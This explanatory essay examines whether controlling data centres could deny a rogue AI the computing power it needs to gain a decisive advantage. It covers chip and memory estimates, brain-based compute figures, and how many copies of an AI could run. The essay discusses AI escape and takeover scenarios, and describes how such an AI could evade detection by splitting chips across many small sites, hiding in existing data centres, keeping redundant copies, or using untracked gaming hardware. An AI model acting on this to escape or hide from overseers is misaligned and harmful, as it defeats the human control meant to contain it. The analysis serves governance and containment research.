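# How much computing power a rogue AI would need, and whether control of data centres could deny it

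## The argument that a rogue AI would need large data centres

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues its own goals and that its developer or operator no longer controls. Researchers who worry about such systems disagree about how far humans could contain one, partly over hardware. AI models run on specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, and a fairly small number of firms own the largest data centres. If a rogue AI needed a great many chips to become dangerous, those firms might be able to cut it off first.

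Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rogue AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity only through research that it has not yet done.
2. That research needs a large amount of computing power.
3. So much computing power exists only in large data centres, or in many sites at once.
4. The people who run those sites can detect the use and stop it.

Conclusion: control of computing power can deny a rogue AI the advantage.

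All four conditions have to hold. If an AI could do its research on a few machines in a rented office, nobody who runs a large data centre would ever notice it. The argument also has an unstated condition, that the operators act before the research succeeds.

### Compute and its uses

People in the field call computing power "compute". They measure the size of a job in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a machine in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

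An AI chip is a processor that performs very many such operations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were once used mainly for video games, as Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* recounts. Drawing a game and running a language model both require huge numbers of simple calculations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and is now used as a unit of computing power. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has chips of any make that together perform like 10,000 H100s. A cluster is a set of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. A data centre is the building that provides clusters with power, cooling and network connections, and a hosting provider is a firm that rents out such hardware.

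AI developers spend compute on training, inference and experiments. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to do work, and each instance running on its own task is called a copy. Experiments test ideas for better AI, often by training many smaller models to see which design does best.

Training is the largest single computing job. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the leading models of 2026 take about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. One H100 at full speed would need some 41,000 years to do this, and 100,000 of them would need about five months, or longer in practice because no cluster keeps its chips fully busy. Running one copy of the trained model takes a tiny fraction of that hardware. This matters for the second premise because an AI that escapes with its own trained weights does not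 need to repeat its training. It would need large amounts of compute only to run many copies of itself as researchers, carry out experiments, or train a successor.

The compute needed for research also depends on the subject. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can. Training it took fewer than 10²³ operations, which 100 H100s at full speed would complete in under two weeks. That figure presumably excludes the failed designs that preceded the final model. A rogue AI that wanted a narrow scientific tool might therefore need far less compute than one that wanted a better general AI.

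### Decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the winner must also be safe from counterattack.

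A common illustration of a decisive advantage is the Manhattan Project, a secret research programme that gave the United States a weapon no other country had. Even that advantage may not have been decisive. The United States had only a few bombs in the first year, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and a large part of its territory. If a monopoly on nuclear weapons was not enough, an escaped AI of roughly human skill, with no army and with states and other AI systems against it, would not have a decisive advantage on its first day. This is why some people think it would have to invent something.

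Nobody has established what a rogue AI would have to invent. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale observes that much thinking on AI policy assumes that a sufficiently advanced AI would let its owner disempower everyone else, and sets out to examine the concrete routes one at a time. Without a specific route, it is hard to say how much research the AI would need to do, so the vagueness of the first premise makes the second vague too.

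An AI could also cause a disaster without doing any research. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, describes two kinds of case. In one, an agent escapes its developer and accumulates computing power, money and infrastructure. In the other, an institution gives an agent access to military supply chains, hospital resources or an energy grid, and the agent misuses that access. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the second case requires only capabilities that already exist and involves no illicit computing. An AI could also kill a large part of humanity and perish in the attempt, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI gained no decisive advantage. The first premise of the compute argument is therefore too strong as a claim about every dangerous AI. It is plausible for an AI that escapes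 with few resources and has to build itself up, and the argument is best read as covering that case.

### Why the hardware looked like an obstacle

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, made this argument in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He expected the first human-level AI to need thousands of GPUs. Renting even a thousand at once was hard, he said, and new data centres take years to build. The software would also be so closely fitted to one arrangement of chips and links that it could not be "plopped somewhere else". Fridman asked whether such a program might spread across the world's phones. Carmack said it might, but that a calculation split over a million phones instead of a thousand GPUs in a warehouse could run at a thousandth of the speed, because the phones' connections are so slow. The possibility did not worry him. But he also predicted that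 AI hardware would become a thousand times more cost-effective within a couple of decades, which would remove most of the obstacle he described.

Gavin Uberti, whose company designs AI chips, went further in a podcast interview published by Colossus (2023). He thought superintelligence would need a data centre "way, way bigger than anything on Earth today", since each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had taken exponentially more compute than the last. This is weak evidence because it extrapolates from a handful of models and comes from someone with a business interest in demand for chips. His comparison with existing data centres is also out of date, since the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, according to Second Thoughts.

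In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes recalls his story about an AI that outlives humanity with one server, one solar cell and one remotely operated robot. The robot builds a second from salvaged car parts, the two build four, and so on. Byrnes concedes that the story "basically falls apart" if controlling each robot in real time takes 10,000 high-end GPUs, because every new robot would have to wait for a new data centre.

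### The exchange over tracking clusters

In December 2023, two commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over whether a rogue AI would need large data centres, in the comments on *AI #43*, an edition of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly round-up of AI news.

One commenter estimated that the models of the day, still below human ability, needed about 128 H100s to run, that human-level performance might take 1,000, and that anything clearly superhuman might take between 2,000 and 100,000. Chips that share one model must constantly pass large intermediate results to each other, so only a cluster with very fast internal links could run such a model. The commenter therefore proposed tracking every cluster in the world able to host a dangerous model. If investigators traced an attack to a particular rack, they could identify the model that ran there and ban it from all other data centres. The commenter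 also wanted shops to sell GPUs without the circuits that link them together, and acknowledged that the scheme would take international coordination.

The reply accepted the logic but disputed the number. A model close to GPT-3.5 already ran, a little slowly, on an expensive home computer, and one at the level of GPT-4 needed perhaps ten times as much computing power. An AI capable enough to be dangerous might need ten to ten thousand times more than that, or about 100 to 100,000 GPUs, a thousandfold range. If it needed 1,000 or more, tracking the sites would not be enormously hard unless the AI had human accomplices. If it needed only 100, tracking them would be harder. Chip and software improvements might eventually reduce the number to ten, and a machine that small could be hidden in almost any room in any building in a developed country.

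The reply also argued that if the true requirement is near the top of the range, nobody will have such an AI until better chips and algorithms have lowered it. A high estimate is therefore a reason to expect delay more than lasting safety. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that physics does not impose a high minimum.

Both commenters were making informed guesses, without measurements, about systems that did not exist. Their exchange does show that the plausible range included both amounts of computing power that a government could find and amounts that it could not. Later work has estimated the limits of detection more carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, rates data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find, those with 10,000 as probably easy, those with 1,000 as unclear, and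 those with fewer than 100 as difficult. Larger data centres are easier to find because they give off more heat. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100-equivalents give off about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that satellites can pick out. At the same ratio, 100 of them would give off about 100 kilowatts and be correspondingly harder to see.

Those thresholds concern buildings that somebody is trying to hide. A rogue AI with money or stolen credentials might instead use chips in a known data centre, where the difficulty is telling what a customer is running. Heim and colleagues give general grounds for optimism here: suppliers can withhold compute because it is physical, anyone with access can measure it, and few firms make the chips or run the largest sites. However, their claim that large users stand out rests mainly on training, which takes tens of thousands of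 chips. It applies only in part to an AI that needs compute just for inference.

Bollinger and colleagues apply the argument to inference. They argue that as models gain more of their ability from long reasoning at the time of use, each reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent has to pass through one of a few cloud providers, which makes that traffic the most reliable place to look. The agent might not need to steal its weights if it can keep buying access, which it can currently do under a pseudonym. The study is based on twelve weeks of work and 14 expert interviews, and its frameworks have not been tested on a real case. Bollinger and colleagues also concede that an agent leaves fewer outward traces as it moves from the cloud to its own hardware, so the chokepoint lasts only while frontier models are too big to run privately.

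Legislators have taken up the "stop it" half of the fourth premise. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, members of the US House of Representatives, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in 2026. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it would require large AI firms to be able to shut down inference or cut off customers on request or in a crisis. Someone would still have to know when to use these powers. A rogue AI may also emerge inside an AI company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses whether AI systems could already start "rogue deployments" within the companies that build them. Such an AI would be running in a large data centre from the beginning, and its own developer would have to notice it.

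### Amount, links and places

The phrase "a lot of compute" conflates the total computing power the work needs, how closely the computers must be linked, and how many places they must be in.

The argument's second premise is about compute per unit of time, because the total compute needed matters only together with a deadline. A job that occupies 10,000 chips for a month would occupy 100 chips for a little over eight years. An AI that was willing to wait could therefore manage with little hardware, provided that nobody found it and the rest of the world did not overtake it in the meantime.

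Whether chips need fast links depends on the kind of work they are doing. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* contrasts training, in which machines exchange enormous amounts of data, with inference, in which models exchange very little. It examines whether governments could slow training without affecting inference by removing fast connections or capping their bandwidth. The same difference would help a rogue AI if its research consisted mostly of thinking. The chips that hold one copy of a large model do need fast links among themselves, as the LessWrong commenter said, but separate copies can exchange text, as human colleagues do, which needs very little bandwidth.

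So a rogue AI could partly choose how many sites to spread its chips across. Ten thousand H100-equivalents in one hall make a 10-megawatt site, which an intelligence service can probably find. The same computing power could be split among a hundred rooms of a hundred chips each, and each room would be near the size at which, according to the draft treaty, searches are expected to become difficult. Chips could also be hidden in existing data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and many of these could host part of a larger cluster. Partly for this reason, it recommends that inspectors track chips rather than buildings.

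This is also why the word "distributed" causes so much confusion. It can mean that the AI must occupy several sites because no single one is big enough. That helps the defenders, because every extra site brings another operator who might notice. It can also mean that the AI is able to split its work across sites until no single piece attracts attention, which hurts the defenders. Or it can mean that one site would be enough, but the AI keeps copies at others in case an operator switches that site off.

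Carmack's point about phones and the LessWrong proposal both count against the option, at least when it means splitting a single model over slow connections, but not against the precaution. An AI that runs complete copies in five rented clusters has not split any model, so slow links between the clusters would hinder it little. To stop it, five operators, perhaps in five countries, would have to recognise the same customer and act before the remaining copies could move.

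## How much compute one capable AI needs to run

An escaped AI first needs enough hardware to run one copy of itself, which is far less than training requires. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but "a single cluster of only a few GPUs" can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

Training a model takes more computing power than running it because training means passing trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. Developers want to finish within months, so they spread the work over as many chips as they can. A finished model working on one task handles only the tokens of that task. Barnett argues that governments could restrain training by monitoring large clusters, but that once a dangerous model exists they would have to monitor every cluster able to run it,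 which is much harder. Governments also could not rely on ordering the developer to delete the model, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and nobody has a way to prove to another country that all of them are gone.

### What the largest open models need

A GPU works fast only on numbers in its own memory, so a cluster's GPUs together need enough memory to hold all of a model's weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). An H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least 13 of them. H100s usually come in machines of eight, and two machines have 1,280 GB, which leaves some room for the text the model is working on.

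The biggest open-weight models of late 2026 need somewhat more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at four bits each, according to its model card. Four bits is half a byte, so the weights take up about 1.4 TB. Holding them requires 18 H100 chips, which means three eight-chip machines. The card also lists a Dell server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips as compatible. Each B300 has more than three times the memory of an H100, so one machine with eight of them could hold the model. Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July 2026 under a licence that lets anyone modify the model and run it locally (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*).

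Other leading open models are smaller than Kimi K3. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* reports that the largest Chinese ones before it were LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters each, and that MiniMax was planning one with 2.7 trillion. The French company Mistral released a model with about 1 trillion parameters in late October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, Mistral's model would fit on seven H100s and DeepSeek's on ten. At a full byte, they would need 13 and 20. Barnett's "only a few" is a slight understatement for models of this size, but not misleading.

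Kimi K3 needs 18 chips to hold its weights in memory, but relatively little arithmetic to produce each token. It divides most of its parameters among 896 sub-networks and uses 16 of these for any one token, so only 104 billion parameters are active at a time. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which comes to about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. One H100 at full speed could do the arithmetic for nearly 5,000 tokens a second. The other 17 chips are needed because the next token may use any of the sub-networks, so all the weights have to be in memory. If the 18 chips served just one copy, their arithmetic units would be idle most of the time, so hosting providers run many conversations on the same chips at once.

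The hardware is expensive to buy but not to rent. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives the price of an H100 as $25,000 or more, so three machines would contain at least $600,000 worth of chips. Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight linked A100s, the H100's predecessor, cost less than $10 an hour to rent.

The figure of 128 H100s for a single copy, suggested in the 2023 exchange on LessWrong, now looks much too high. Kimi K3 fits on a seventh of that hardware and is far more capable than anything from 2023. Its developer, Moonshot AI, reports that it scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 42%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

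An escaped AI might well be a closed model, and developers seldom publish the size of their closed models. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 is the only closed model with a parameter count (1.8 trillion). Open models are a fair guide only if they are close behind in capability, as they have been recently. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. A closed model five times the size of Kimi K3 would need about 90 H100s, and one ten times the size would need about 175. The draft treaty on superintelligence rates data centres with fewer than 100 chips as difficult to find, and a single copy would need more chips than that only if the model were unusually large.

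### An estimate from the human brain

Nobody knows whether today's kind of model could do research that overturns the balance of power. The human brain offers another starting point, since the amount of computation it does is enough for a very good scientist. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which Byrnes published in 2023 and has revised since, takes this approach. Byrnes considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as good at inventing new science as the mathematician John von Neumann, and asks what it would take to run one about three years after people have learned how to build it. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed, and an 85% chance that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

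The calculation counts signals. Neurons, the brain's nerve cells, send each other pulses called spikes across connections called synapses. So:

compute per second = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Byrnes takes his inputs from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike that crosses a synapse. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the range runs from a hundredth of an H100 to 100 H100s.

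Byrnes argues for the low end of the range for each quantity. He traces the count of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to someone rounding up several figures at once. He thinks a rate of 0.1 spikes per second fits the evidence better than 1. He counts one operation per spike, partly because of a paper that models what a cortical neuron does with its inputs as little more than ANDs and ORs. That gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

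Byrnes then argues that even this figure is too high, because it measures the computation needed to imitate neurons, and an AI only needs to run the same algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes far longer. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so in real time on a PC a thousand times faster, although rough imitations that played the same games had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would therefore cut the brain figure by perhaps a factor of 100, though he admits that he has no justification for that particular number. He keeps 10¹⁴ as a "very conservative upper bound". The RTX 4090 performs about the same number of operations per second, 8.3 × 10¹³.

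Another reason to think the brain is a loose upper bound is that evolution did not select brains for doing science. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that superhuman chess turned out to need a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would far outperform people at both. He said that science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better.

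### How much an AI would have to remember

However fast a chip is, the AI's knowledge must also fit in its memory. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so at one byte per synapse an equivalent AI would need 100 TB. Byrnes thinks the brain stores ten thousand times less, about 10 GB. He starts from GPT-3, a 2020 language model whose weights he thinks would compress to about 100 GB. He guesses that GPT-3 holds 100 times as much grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge as any person, so a person's knowledge of this kind would take up about 1 GB. If it occupies a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB. As a check, a person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

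In June 2024 Byrnes raised his figure for stored knowledge from 10 GB to 100 GB, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He says the change made little difference to his overall view, but it does make it harder to see a gaming PC being enough. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB would not fit. The card can read about 1,000 GB a second, so even if the knowledge did fit, the card could go through it only ten times a second, compared with 100 times for 10 GB. Byrnes's best answer is that people do not search everything they know each time they have a thought. Most memories go unused until something prompts them, so an AI might keep most of its knowledge in slower storage.

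Commenters disputed the step from brain to GPU. One accepted the count of 10¹⁴ spikes per second but pointed out that a GPU reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large tables of numbers. Most possible links between the brain's neurons do not exist, and a GPU that treated the missing links as zeros would have to process at least ten times as many entries, a hundred times a second, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The same commenter argued that the time taken to read data would limit the chip's speed in any case. Such a network would need to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 reads 10¹², so one brain-like AI would need 100 of the cards. Another commenter, an engineer who works on inference chips, thought that memory was the main obstacle. He calculated that, at one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, an AI would need about 960 data-centre GPUs, and the whole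 system might cost $50 million.

Byrnes replied that a programmer would not have to copy the brain's layout one synapse at a time. By his figures, the language areas of the cortex perform about 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take, while GPT-3 does something vaguely comparable with a tenth as many. He argued that if the brain's bulky way of storing information saved computation, the brain should need fewer operations than GPT-3. The first commenter thought the two were about equal within the uncertainty, and noted that the brain learns language from far less text.

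The argument is unresolved because nobody knows the brain's algorithm. Kimi K3 is some indirect evidence, since it can already write software and answer graduate-level science questions with 1.4 TB of memory. That is about a fiftieth of the engineer's figure and far less than one byte per synapse. But it is still 14 times Byrnes's revised figure of 100 GB, so it does not show that 100 GB would be enough.

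### The extremes, and what each estimate assumes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Barnett works, has made a much more radical claim. He said a superintelligence could probably run a human-equivalent mind at human speed on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982. He thought human programmers might eventually get one to run on a home computer from 1995, though this could take them a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim. He cites a reply that handling live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which already exceeds what a 286 can do. A 286 can also address at most 16 megabytes of memory. Byrnes doubts that this could hold enough knowledge about the world, and the chip is too slow to work everything out afresh instead of storing it.

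At the other extreme, when Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was that it would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 300 H100s, to run a human-level AI five years after one was first demonstrated. He thought that was more than 3,000 times too high. The only specific argument he found for such numbers was that evolution should have brought the brain close to the physical minimum of energy per computation, so its energy use would imply a great deal of computing. He answered that neurons spend much of their energy on moving signals.

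| Estimate | Amount | H100s needed | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s; 10 to 100 GB | 1 or 2 | An efficient method that nobody has invented yet |
| Size of Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 1.4 TB | 18 | A language model of 2026 |
| Carlsmith's inputs | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Up to 100 | Computation on the scale of the brain's |
| First commenter | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | About 100 | A sparse, brain-like network on ordinary GPUs |
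| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 300 | Human-level AI five years after its first demonstration |
| Engineer | 68 TB | 850 | One byte for every synapse |

The table converts each amount into chips, assuming 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 80 GB per chip, so the engineer's figure is slightly below his own 960. The estimates differ so much partly because they are about different AIs, and only Kimi K3's figure describes a system that exists. Byrnes is confident that an AI of von Neumann's ability will need important new ideas, and by 2025 he was predicting that language models would never reach that level, however large they became. His gaming PC estimate is therefore a forecast about a future invention, and doesn't apply to any AI that could escape today. He suspects that the Metaculus forecasters were imagining something else, perhaps a much larger language model that meets a lower standard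 by brute force.

No one knows how soon a more efficient method might appear. One reader told Byrnes that if language models stall, there is no strong reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Another replied that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime now costs only about $200,000, so a great many people can afford to look for a better method.

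If someone did find it, the gap between the compute needed for training and for running might also shrink. Raising a person to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. The writer Holden Karnofsky has put the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference. If the ratio were near 20 and the AI could run on one gaming PC, somebody could train it from scratch on untraceable hardware. Barnett also warns that the sharp distinction between training and inference is a feature of current methods and may blur.

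Much of this disagreement matters less than it seems to for the argument about data centres. An AI that fits on one gaming PC would be practically as hard to find as one that fits on a 286. No estimate in the table exceeds 1,000 chips, the size at which the draft treaty calls detection unclear, so searching for suspicious buildings would be an unreliable way to find one copy even if the engineer were right.

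### How far gaming hardware trails the frontier

Ordinary shops sell gaming cards, and no authority tracks who owns them. The best current card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, costs about $2,000 and needs no special building or cooling. It has 32 GB of memory, enough for 64 billion parameters at four bits each. Kimi K3 has about 40 times as many parameters, so an AI running on a single card would have to be a much smaller model.

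It would also be less capable, though not by as much as the difference in size suggests. Epoch AI found that models that run on a single RTX 5090 match the world's best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 31 billion parameters, released in July 2025, scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, one point more than OpenAI's o1 from the previous December. GPT-5 came out about a week later and scored 69.

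The real lag may be longer, since Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests. The measurement is also about a year old, as its table of models ends in August 2025. The four-month lag measured in 2026 is for open models of any size, not specifically those that fit on one card. A more recent forecast implies a longer lag for small hardware. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a leading open model of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months, an estimate he called conservative.

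A rogue AI confined to gaming cards would therefore face opponents whose systems were about a year ahead of it and ran on far more hardware. Byrnes does not find this as reassuring as some people do, because he thinks many kinds of destruction depend on an AI's absolute ability rather than its ability relative to rival systems. If responsible people have better AI, it protects the world only if they use it for defence, and he points out that clever people and powerful institutions have so far failed to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

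### One copy and a research programme

This weakens the second premise, that the AI's research needs a large amount of computing power, but doesn't refute it. If one brilliant scientist could carry out the plan, the premise is false for that plan, because one copy of the AI needs a few machines at most. Byrnes thinks that one or a few AIs of von Neumann's ability could probably create and release a deadly pandemic. But a pandemic alone would not give the AI a decisive advantage.

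Models do better when they reason for longer. Barnett mentions that if dangerous ability appeared only after an enormous amount of reasoning, large clusters might be the only practical place to run even a single copy. On a fixed set of chips, however, longer reasoning mainly takes more time, and an AI might be able to wait.

The second premise is stronger if the research needs thousands of workers or experiments that themselves use a lot of compute. A thousand copies of Kimi K3 would occupy 24,000 H100s if each ran on its own three machines, and that many chips would be much harder to hide. The actual need is far smaller, because the chips that hold one copy have enough spare processing capacity to run many more.

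## How many copies decisive research would take

An AI of roughly human ability could try to overpower humanity by running an enormous number of copies of itself, or by becoming so much more capable than people that a few copies would be enough. *AGI Takeoff Dynamics*, a post on the EA Forum, calls the first a "quantity explosion" and the second an "intelligence explosion". It suggests that an AI might try copying first, because improving itself could take a massive amount of compute and data, and might break the AI or change its goals.

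The argument that controlling data centres could deny a rogue AI the computing power it needs is strongest if the AI relies on running many copies, since one that relied on the quality of its thinking might need very little hardware.

### A population the size of a country

Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware for a huge population. Karnofsky estimates its size by dividing the compute for training by the compute for running one copy:

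10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

The compute that trained the AI could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky adapts both inputs from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. His figure for the compute needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her estimate, the same training compute would run 30 million copies. But he adds that using all of her central assumptions would make the population larger, since they imply that the AI arrives later and takes more compute to train.

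Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects fewer copies at an earlier date. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that developers could use the resources that trained a powerful AI to run "millions of instances of it", on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a thought experiment, he also imagines 50 million such geniuses appearing at once, but he does not derive that number.

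Most of the gap between "hundreds of millions" and "millions" comes from the size of the training run. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post that compares several of these estimates, projects that the largest run of 2027 will take 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 260 times less than Karnofsky assumed for 2036. If a copy still needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that much compute would run 1.2 million copies for a year. Training runs usually last closer to 100 days than a year, so the cluster could run about 4.5 million copies at once. Amodei does not show his calculation, but his figure is in the same range.

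The remaining difference is partly one of units. Karnofsky counts copies that each do one person's work, whereas each of Amodei's instances would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 people. *Counting AGIs* therefore treats Amodei's estimate as equivalent to hundreds of millions of people.

Both men are counting the copies the developer could run. A rogue AI that secretly took over its developer's cluster might have much of that hardware, but one that escaped with only its weights would have to find its own. The key figure would then be how many copies each chip can run.

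### Copies per chip

A model with 10¹¹ active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. An H100 at full speed could produce 5,000 tokens a second, but chips running language models spend much of their time waiting for data. If the H100 reaches 10 to 30% of full speed, or 500 to 1,500 tokens a second, and each AI worker needs 50 tokens a second, one chip can support 10 to 30 workers.

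The example's 50 tokens a second for each worker is generous. *Counting AGIs* describes a calculation by the researcher Tom Davidson that treats 10 tokens a second as the output of one human. By that standard, each worker thinks at five times human speed. It could also work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as a person with an ordinary job.

The count is sensitive to the size of the model and the speed of each copy:

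| Assumption | Copies per chip | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 10–30 | 160–480 | 10,000–30,000 | 1–3 million |
| Same model, 10 tokens a second | 50–150 | 800–2,400 | 50,000–150,000 | 5–15 million |
| 10¹² active parameters, 50 tokens a second | 1–3 | Probably none | 1,000–3,000 | 100,000–300,000 |
| Ten chips needed for each copy | 0.1 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

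Sixteen H100s probably could not run the model with 10¹² active parameters at all, since a model ten times the size of Kimi K3 needs about 175 of them. The last row is for a much less efficient AI, such as one that copied the brain's structure.

Memory could limit how many copies run at once on a small cluster. On 16 H100s, a model with 1,000 GB of weights leaves 280 GB for the text the copies are working on. That is 1.75 GB each for 160 copies, or less than 0.6 GB each for 480. Copies that had to keep long documents or a large program in memory might need more, so fewer could run at once.

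Memory also limits how fast each copy can think. Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) puts the speed at which a high-end GPU reads its memory at roughly 10¹² bytes a second. Sixteen such chips could together read 1,000 GB of weights 16 times a second. With hundreds of copies running, each step uses nearly all the weights, so each copy would generate about 16 tokens a second. An H100 reads memory roughly three times as fast as Cannell's figure, which brings the speed back to about 50 tokens a second. In either case, many copies can share each reading of the weights, so slow memory need not reduce the total work much.

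Davidson's own estimate started from GPT-4. He took its training compute as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies a cluster performing 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He assumed 10¹² FLOP per token, so the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second, equal to the output of 300,000 humans. Each human-equivalent therefore uses 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same as a worker in the example above. Davidson expected the number of human-equivalents to grow tenfold with each new generation of GPT, because training compute rises faster than the compute needed to run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, assuming that better methods would keep the compute needed to run a model constant.

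These figures are numbers of copies, and each copy may contribute less than one good researcher. Cannell points out that a population of AIs would consist of many instances of a few minds. If one of 10,000 copies misses a flaw in a plan, the others may miss it too. Giving copies different tasks and training some as specialists would help, and Amodei expects developers to do both, but the copies would still be less varied than 10,000 people.

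Even so, 1,000 chips seem to provide a great deal of labour. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind recent progress in AI. An AI could run that many copies on a cluster that inspectors might or might not find, according to the draft treaty on superintelligence. Running as many copies as a country has people would take 100,000 chips or more, which are hard to hide in one place. So the second premise, that the research takes a lot of compute, depends on whether it needs ten thousand copies or ten million.

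### Ten billion brains

Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known scenario does not require many copies of an AI. An AI of about human ability rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more intelligent within days or hours, invents molecular machines that can manufacture almost anything, and kills everyone. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and its sequel, Cannell argues that such a gain in intelligence would take far more hardware than Yudkowsky assumes.

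He quantified the argument in an online discussion by assuming that the best possible AI needs ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts to match one human brain, and that overpowering humanity takes as much thought as ten billion brains can provide. The AI would then need 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts of power, about five times humanity's total energy use. Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs.

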